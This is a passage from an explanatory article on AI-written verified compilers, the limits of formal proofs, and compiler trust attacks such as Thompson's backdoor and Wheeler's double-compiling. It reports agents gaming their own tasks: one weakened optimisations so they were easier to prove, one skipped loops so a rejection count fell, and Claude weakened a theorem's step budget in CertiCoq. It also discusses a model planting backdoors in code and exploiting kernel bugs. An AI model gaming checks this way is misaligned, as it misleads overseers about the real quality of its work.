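The last row makes Axon's code look faster than it usually is. To keep track of the smallest element, gfortran used an instruction that has to wait for the previous comparison to finish, while Axon used an ordinary branch, which the processor can predict so that it can continue without waiting. Excluding that benchmark, Axon's code is about 2.4 times slower than gfortran's on average.

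Axon has several disadvantages against gfortran elsewhere. It checks array indexes at run time unless it can show in advance that they are in range, while the Fortran versions have no such checks. It makes poorer use of registers. In two of the benchmarks, including the hydrodynamics one, gfortran handles several numbers with one instruction, which Axon doesn't do.

An early design decision also slows down array access. Axon's three-address code reads or writes an array element with a single instruction, although the processor must first calculate the array's starting address. That address is the same in every iteration of a loop, so a compiler would normally calculate it once before the loop. Axon can't move the calculation because its three-address code has no separate instruction for it.

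The compile times are a bigger problem. Axon took nearly 103 seconds to compile the hydrodynamics benchmark with optimisation and about one second without. Axon's checker is slow even though it doesn't have to search for proofs. For the simpler optimisations, checking certificates took roughly 90% or more of the optimisation time. For register allocation, the most complex optimisation, checking took less than 2%.

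### The parts without proofs

The proofs cover the steps from a syntax tree to a data structure that represents assembly code. The parser that builds the tree (about 650 lines) and the printer that writes the assembly as text (about 580) are unproved. The theorems rely on the definition of the source language (about 200 lines) and the model of the processor (about 500), so they can't show that either is right. Rinard looked through all four and found them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

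Floating-point arithmetic depends on assumptions as well. A few axioms state that the source language and the processor do it identically. One part of the model doesn't match the processor. ARM chips can multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds only once, at the end, but Axon's model of that instruction also rounds after the multiplication. Suppose a program calculates x·x − y, where x is 1 + 2<sup>−30</sup> and y is 1 + 2<sup>−29</sup>:

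```
exact value of x·x        1 + 2^-29 + 2^-60
result in Axon's model    0        (the 2^-60 is lost in rounding)
result on the processor   2^-60
```

If Axon merges the two operations into that instruction and the program then tests whether the result is zero, the real processor takes the opposite branch from the one in the proof.

The simple source language saved much proof work. Axon programs have a fixed set of variables, one-dimensional arrays, `if` and `while`, but no procedures, pointers or dynamic memory, which account for much of the difficulty in C. The 34 days are therefore not comparable with the three person-years that CompCert took, and the model had almost certainly learned from CompCert. Rinard argues that an inconvenient language matters less when agents write the programs, because they can flatten arrays and rearrange control flow themselves. That worked for the benchmarks,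 but this rewriting is another translation without a proof, and a database that has to allocate memory as it runs would be awkward to write in Axon, if it were possible at all.

de Moura's ten agents made a different trade in their weekend project. Their language has functions, strings and dynamic memory, but no floating-point numbers.

### Random tests two months later

Rinard claimed only that nobody needs to audit the verified code. Levine (2026), in *Paper*, a post to the comp.compilers newsgroup, took this as the broader claim that machine-written proofs remove the need for tests, and wrote that it "seems a wee bit aggressive". The unverified parts of Axon did need more testing.

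Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write random tests for Axon and repair the faults they found. One test ran 8,200 short instruction sequences both in the processor model and on a real processor, and 6,760 of them (82%) exposed a fault. The sequences were random and the compiler might never emit many of them, so this figure isn't a miscompilation rate. All the failures came from a few defects, most of them in the printer. For example, the printer always wrote the result of certain logical operations to the same register, whatever the instruction specified.

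The worst defect was in the processor model itself. It compared floating-point numbers by treating their bits as signed integers, which works for positive numbers but reverses the order of negative ones:

```
number     its 64 bits, read as a signed integer
−1.0       −4,616,189,618,054,758,400
−2.0       −4,611,686,018,427,387,904
```

The second integer is larger, so in the model −2 was greater than −1. Lean had checked the proofs correctly, but the model they were about didn't match the real processor. The agent fixed this by changing the model, the printer and 24 lines of proof. Another 4,600 random sequences then ran without a fault.

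The parser failed on all 13.8 million random programs, but for a less alarming reason. Axon's printer, which turns syntax trees back into source text, wrote a separate declaration for each variable, while the parser accepted only one declaration for all of them. Apparently nobody had tried the two together. Four small repairs fixed this and three similar mismatches.

The tests also looked for certificates that the checker rejected. About 14,000 random programs revealed 14 causes. In eight cases the checker was too strict, and in five a pass had supplied a bad certificate. In only one was the optimisation itself wrong:

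```
a = 5
b = 7       nothing ever reads b
print a
```

The register allocator treated `b` as needing no lasting storage, so it could give `b` the same register as `a`. A program compiled that way would print 7. The checker had been rejecting the faulty code, so users lost some speed but never got a wrong answer.

The agent removed all 14 causes, for about $149 at Anthropic's published prices, and updated the checker's proof whenever it changed the checker. But the number of rejections is an imperfect measure of progress. In one case, the agent eliminated rejections by making the optimisation skip the loops that caused them, which left the compiled code no faster than before.

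Rinard also asked whether the agent had tailored Axon to the 24 benchmarks used to develop it. The evidence suggests it had not, because Axon needed only a few local repairs to handle thousands of new programs. The evidence on Claude's C Compiler pointed the same way. But Axon's language is much smaller than C, so there is less for random programs to test.

### Certificates or full proofs?

Axon also made it possible to measure how much work certificates save. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write the same three optimisations twice, once with certificates and once with a full proof:

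| Optimisation | Agent's time with certificates | Agent's time with a full proof | Lines of proof written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 4,348 |
| Removing unreachable code and unused assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8,158 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 6,131 |

The full proofs took about 8 to 20 times as long as the certificate versions, partly because the checker already existed. It sometimes rejected correct certificates, and the agent then had to extend it and repair its proof. If that work is counted towards the certificate versions, the full proofs took 3.5 to 4.3 times the effort. The agent wrote the certificate versions first, so it already knew the optimisations when it started on the proofs, which may have narrowed the gap.

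The agent kept trying to make the proofs easier by doing less. At first it replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them, which avoided having to renumber the targets of jumps. It handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment. It also treated an assignment as unused only if nothing anywhere in the program read that variable, so it would have kept the first line here:

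```
x = 1
x = 2
print x
```

Each of these versions could have a valid correctness proof, because refinement doesn't require an optimisation to improve the program. The easiest optimisation to prove correct is one that leaves the program unchanged. Rinard had to notice the restrictions and tell the agent to remove them. He typed 37 prompts while the agent developed the proved version of the second optimisation in the table, compared with seven for the certificate version.

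The agent also chose slow algorithms because they were easier to reason about. Early on, its proved version of constant replacement was too slow to use on the larger benchmarks. Even after several rounds of improvement, it took 4.1 seconds on the hydrodynamics benchmark, while the certificate version took 0.43 seconds, nearly all for checking. The proved version could be faster on small programs because it has nothing to check. On one short benchmark it took 5 milliseconds, compared with 9 for the certificate version.

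Rinard therefore suggests using certificates while an optimisation is still changing and proving it once it has settled down. Rinard expected the gap in effort to be wider for harder optimisations such as lazy code motion, which avoids repeating a calculation that the program has already done. In this fragment, the program multiplies `a` by `b` twice whenever `c` is true:

```c
if (c) y = a * b;
z = a * b;
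```

The optimised program does the multiplication once on either path and keeps the result for `z`. To find such cases, the compiler must determine which calculations the program will need later as well as which it has already done.

By July, a Claude agent had proved this optimisation in another compiler, Nexis, which uses full proofs instead of certificates. *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes these as the first machine-checked proofs that lazy code motion is both correct and optimal. Proving optimality matters when an agent is inclined to narrow the job, because it rules out an optimisation that is correct only because it does nothing. However, Nexis's base language is even simpler than Axon's, with whole numbers but no arrays or floating-point arithmetic.

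## What a proof leaves to be trusted

Lean can confirm that Axon's theorems follow from its definitions of the source language and the processor. Whether the compiled programs work on a real computer also depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean.

Take `share`, the C function that adds `a` and `b` and divides the sum by `n`, and suppose its compiler comes with a correctness proof. The program could still give a wrong answer in any of these ways:

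| Part of the trusted base | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Definition of the source language | It rounds quotients down, as Python does, but C rounds towards zero, so −7 / 2 gives −4 instead of −3 |
| Theorem | It covers only programs without division |
| Model of the processor | In the model, `cdq` leaves `edx` unchanged, so the compiler keeps `n` there and a real chip overwrites it |
| Proof checker | It accepts a false proof, so the compiler could be wrong in any way at all |
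| Unproved parser | It builds the tree for `n / sum` |
| Assembler | It writes `f7 fa`, which divides by `edx`, instead of `f7 f9`, which divides by `ecx` |
| Processor | One flipped bit turns `f7 f9` into `f7 f8`, which divides the sum by itself and gives 1 |

### Testing the definitions

If the definition of the source language is wrong, the compiler correctly translates a slightly different language, and if the processor model is wrong, it produces correct code for a slightly different chip. The proof may be just as easy to complete with either error, so completing it doesn't rule them out.

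The best way to check a definition is to write it so that it can run as a program, then give the same input to it and to the real compiler or chip and compare the results. Rinard's agent found the mistake in Axon's floating-point comparisons this way.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, describe a much larger attempt. Python has no precise written definition. Its manual says little about odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary in the middle of a search of that dictionary. In practice the language is whatever CPython, the standard interpreter, does. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. One of them works out how many numbers a range contains:

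```
1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step        if step > 0 and lo < hi
```

Counting from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4 numbers, which are 0, 3, 6 and 9. CPython does the subtraction with unsigned 64-bit numbers, which wrap around at 2<sup>64</sup>. Lean's integers have no upper limit, so the Lean copy uses a subtraction that wraps around too.

The agents compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython. The proof attempts also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

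### When a model writes the specification

A theorem is harder to test than a definition, because there may be nothing to compare it with. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof they produce. But the checker can't detect whether the theorem states the intended property.

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had formalised one of the company's software kits and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree that the bugs were real but deny that a run like this can establish that the code is correct. The model reads the program, writes its own version in Lean, decides what to prove and proves it. If the Lean version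 leaves out an error path, the real program can still fail even though the proof succeeds.

In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a distributed database that uses a published protocol called Raft to keep its copies of the data consistent. Claude returned essentially the description from the appendix of the Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

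The theorem can also be true but useless. Another benchmark gave models a deliberately false step to formalise: if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51. (The right answer is 5 × 9 = 45.) One model wrote:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes x a natural number. No natural power of 3 equals 5, so the condition never holds, and a theorem with an impossible condition is true whatever its conclusion.

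This could easily happen with a compiler. If a mistake in the definition of a "safe" source program excluded every program, the correctness theorem would hold for any compiler, however bad. An agent rewarded for finishing the proof also has a reason to weaken the theorem, as Claude did with the step budget in CertiCoq.

Tolmach and Klaus mention two other studies. In one, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. In the other, language models judging model-written specifications for Rust programs missed a quarter of the faults. Asking another model to review the theorem therefore helps, but it leaves many mistakes.

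Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about proofs but objects to how people talk about them. Anyone can check a bug report by running the program and watching it fail, but a proof is a claim about all inputs, and one mistake in the definitions can invalidate it. Other researchers reviewed the definitions for CompCert and seL4 and built their own systems on top, and people still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than that kind of review can handle. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties they proved and what they assumed.

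A customer can't tell from the word "verified" which functions have proofs, or what those proofs establish. A dispute over cryptographic software supports this. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) says the firm published five vulnerabilities in libraries from Cryspen, a company that uses formal verification. Cryspen replied with a post about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software says Cryspen also accused it of acting in bad faith.

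The usual reply is that people can read a short specification, but not 100,000 lines of code. Axon's language definition and processor model total about 700 lines. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need seven hours to read them and 25 working weeks to read Claude's C Compiler.

This is a strong argument for small languages, but a short text can still be hard to check. The useless theorem about powers of 3 fits on one line. Axon's wrong floating-point comparison was in those 700 lines, which Rinard had looked through. Definitions of full-sized languages aren't short. Andrews and Zhang's Lean files already contain 613,318 lines, including the proofs. Specifications that compare two programs are the easiest to review, because they stay short however complicated the programs are. An example is the requirement that a new function always returns what the old one did.

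Reviewers can also test a theorem by looking for an example that meets its conditions, which would have exposed the problem with 3<sup>x</sup> = 5 at once. Or they can replace the compiler with a broken one and check whether the theorem still holds. If it holds for a compiler that always outputs `return 0`, it is too weak.

A proof covers only one of the gaps between what people want and what a computer does. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, proofs give assurance that the implementation meets the specification, but none that the specification matches the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds another gap, between the properties people care about and the specification meant to ensure them. Keles thinks these gaps are widest in software close to the user, where correctness is partly a matter of taste. Compilers are a good case for proof by that standard, because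 refinement is an exact condition that researchers have worked with for decades.

### The proof checker and its axioms

If a proof checker accepts even one false statement, it can accept all of them. Suppose someone proves that 1 = 0. Then any two numbers n and m are equal:

```
n  =  m + (n − m)·1  =  m + (n − m)·0  =  m
```

An agent could "prove" any compiler correct if it found a bug that made false statements provable. Lean and Rocq therefore send every proof through a kernel, a fairly small program that checks each step. The rest of the system only proposes proofs, so it can be as unreliable as a language model. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker like this. That may be a little too confident, because Rocq's developers keep a public list of past bugs that made false statements provable. Keles notes that when people discuss new Lean proofs,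 they now consider the possibility that a model has exploited a kernel bug.

A second, independently written checker makes it much less likely that a false proof will be accepted, because the proof would have to get past both. Lean has several independent checkers. Keles says a tool called comparator is also becoming the standard way to validate a Lean proof. It checks that the submitted theorem is the one originally set, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

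Axioms are statements that the checker accepts without proof. Lean can list the ones a theorem relies on:

```
#print axioms compiler_correct
    propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound
```

These three axioms are standard, and most mathematics in Lean uses them. If the list included `sorryAx`, the proof would have a gap. Lean can also accept the result of running compiled code as a proof step, which adds an extra axiom to the list. Lean's compiler must then be trusted too, because a miscompilation could make a false theorem look proved.

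The list wouldn't reveal the impossible condition in the theorem about 3<sup>x</sup>, because that condition is part of the theorem and not an axiom. It also wouldn't reveal a wrong definition.

### Unproved code and the hardware

Most verified compilers have unproved code at both ends. Axon's parser and printer had bugs, and lean-zip depended on a faulty Lean runtime. Developers can extend the proof to such code or check its output each time. An assembler is a good candidate for checking. A disassembler from another source can turn the finished file back into instructions, and a simple program can compare them with the instructions the compiler produced. For `share`, the disassembler would turn `f7 fa` into `idiv edx`, which doesn't match the compiler's instruction.

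The theorems about CompCert and Axon concern definitions in Rocq and Lean, but users run binaries, and the translation from definition to binary is also unproved. Rocq turns CompCert into an OCaml program, which the OCaml compiler then compiles. Lean translates its programs to C, which a C compiler then compiles. A bug in one of those compilers could break a verified compiler without affecting its proof. CakeML's developers avoided this by running their compiler on its own source inside the proof assistant, so their theorem also covers the resulting machine code.

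The chip must also be trusted. In 1994 Intel's Pentium was found to divide certain floating-point numbers wrongly, and a proof that assumed correct division would not have protected against this. Random tests on real chips, like those for Axon, can find some design faults of this kind, but they can't rule out a bit flip caused by radiation or an ageing part.

LAPSE, a framework by Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026), translates machine code into a form whose semantics include such hardware faults, so a proof has to hold for every fault that the chosen model allows. If that model allowed one flipped bit in an instruction, no one could prove `share` correct as it stands. The programmer might have to make it do the division twice and compare the answers.

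### Thompson's attack

A fault in the compiler that builds another compiler could also be deliberate. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker first changes the source of a C compiler so that it recognises the system's login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this. So the attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes again. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary and restores the original source. From then on the compiler behaves like this:

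```
clean login source       →   login program with a secret password
clean compiler source    →   another compromised compiler
anything else            →   a correct program
```

The source code of both programs is now clean, but recompiling the compiler doesn't remove the flaw. The only compiler available to do it is the compromised one, so the flaw passes to every later version. Random testing would almost certainly miss the attack, because only two programs trigger it.

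A proof about the source code wouldn't reveal the attack either, but a proof about the machine code could if the theorem is strong enough. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* points out that such a proof doesn't require listing possible attacks in advance. If a program provably does exactly what it should on every input, it can't also accept a secret password. A weaker theorem, such as one showing that a login program never crashes, wouldn't rule one out.

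### Wheeler's double compilation

David A. Wheeler developed a practical check called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler from a different source. Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its source code and T the second compiler, and write A(s) for the binary that A produces from s:

```
A(s) = A       the suspect compiler reproduces itself
T(s) = X       the second compiler compiles the same source
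X(s) = Y       the result compiles that source again
Y = A ?
```

X and A contain different machine code because T chooses its instructions differently. But if nobody has tampered with either, both are translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output from the same input, and Y should match A byte for byte. If A is compromised in Thompson's way, it contains the hidden additions that Y lacks.

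The test assumes that T compiles this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same attack, though T may have other bugs and even backdoors. Compilation must be deterministic, since a time stamp in the output would make even untampered binaries differ. The tools that run the test and compare the files must also be trustworthy. If these assumptions hold, a match shows that A corresponds to its source, but the source itself may still be flawed.

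That limit matters more when the author is a model. Thompson hid his backdoor in the compiler's binary because people read compiler source. Claude's C Compiler has about 100,000 lines that hardly anyone has read, so a model trained to plant backdoors could put one in the source. Double-compiling wouldn't detect it, because the binary would match the source.

A suitable T also gets harder to find, because two compilers written by the same model, or by models with similar training, could contain the same flaw. For a compiler written in C, a version of GCC from before language models wrote code would be a safer choice, and it wouldn't matter if its output was slow. Claude's C Compiler is written in Rust, so the compiler under suspicion would be the Rust compiler that built it.

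None of this works when the model itself does the translation. Its weights come from training data, so there is no source program to recompile, and the same prompt can produce different output each time.

### Proofs about the machine code itself

It is possible to avoid trusting the compiler by ignoring how the machine code came about and proving something about the code directly. This RISC-V loop adds up the bytes of an input, with `a0` as the current address and `a1` as the address just past the end:

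```
loop:  lbu   t0, 0(a0)       read the byte at a0
       add   t1, t1, t0      add it to the total
       addi  a0, a0, 1       move to the next byte
       bltu  a0, a1, loop    repeat while a0 < a1
```

To prove that the loop never reads outside the input, we need to show that `a0` is inside the input at the start of every round. This is true for every round after the first, because each round moves `a0` up by one and the loop continues only if `a0` is still below `a1`. But if the input is empty, `a0` already equals `a1` on the first round, so the proof fails, and the code does read one byte too many. The proof doesn't involve C or depend on whether a compiler, a person or a model wrote the loop.

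Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used this approach for their proofs about 123 libraries in October 2026. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. It uses small test programs that pass a block of bytes to a library. The researchers turned these tests into theorems about compiled RISC-V programs:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB:
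    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory error or failed assertion
```

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved theorems of this form for 239 test programs within a few weeks, and that Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026), though Keles writes of a billion. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 per instruction. It also says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parser. Where Claude had to change a library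 to finish the proof, the theorem is about the repaired version, so users of the old one are no safer until they update.

The theorem is much weaker than correctness, since an XML parser that returned an empty tree for every file would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use, in a model with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. OpenNET reports a stronger result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which Claude proved to conform to the published standard for the format.

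Most people also run different binaries from the ones the proofs cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, repeats Anthropic's caveat that the proofs are about RISC-V programs that include musl, a small C library, while most users have x86 or ARM chips and load a larger library, glibc, when the program starts. A compiler had to produce the code these users run separately, and the proofs would not cover a miscompilation in it.

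Leip's team at the security company Zellic, together with V12, began working on x86 in September 2026. The x86 instruction set is far more complicated than RISC-V's, and glibc adds to the difficulty because it typically runs about ten times as many different instructions as musl before it reaches a program's `main` function. The musl routine for comparing two strings on RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them jumps, while the glibc routine for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

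By the end of October they had a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, which Leip believes is the first of its kind. The theorem states that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up, but limits what the run can do before then, such as what it can print. The proof assumes a particular model of processor, a kernel that always grants the program's requests for memory, and no outside interference. The processor assumption can easily fail on another computer, because glibc chooses its string routines to suit the processor and may run different code there.

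Keles welcomes proofs about binaries because they remove both the compiler and the definition of the source language from the trusted base. That base is still large, because it includes the models of the processor and of Linux. Each proof also applies to only one build, and someone has to repair it when a new compiler version or a different optimisation setting changes the machine code. Proofs about machine code therefore make most sense for programs that many people run in exactly the same form.

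An author at zkSecurity avoids the compiler altogether by having Claude Code write RISC-V assembly directly and prove it correct in Lean. The programs are for zero-knowledge virtual machines, the systems that Tan and colleagues attacked through compiler bugs. Failures in these machines are hard to diagnose because outsiders see little more than cryptographic data. The idea comes from a 2013 paper that used Coq as an assembler. The author had wanted to try it for about ten years but was put off by having to write the proofs by hand.
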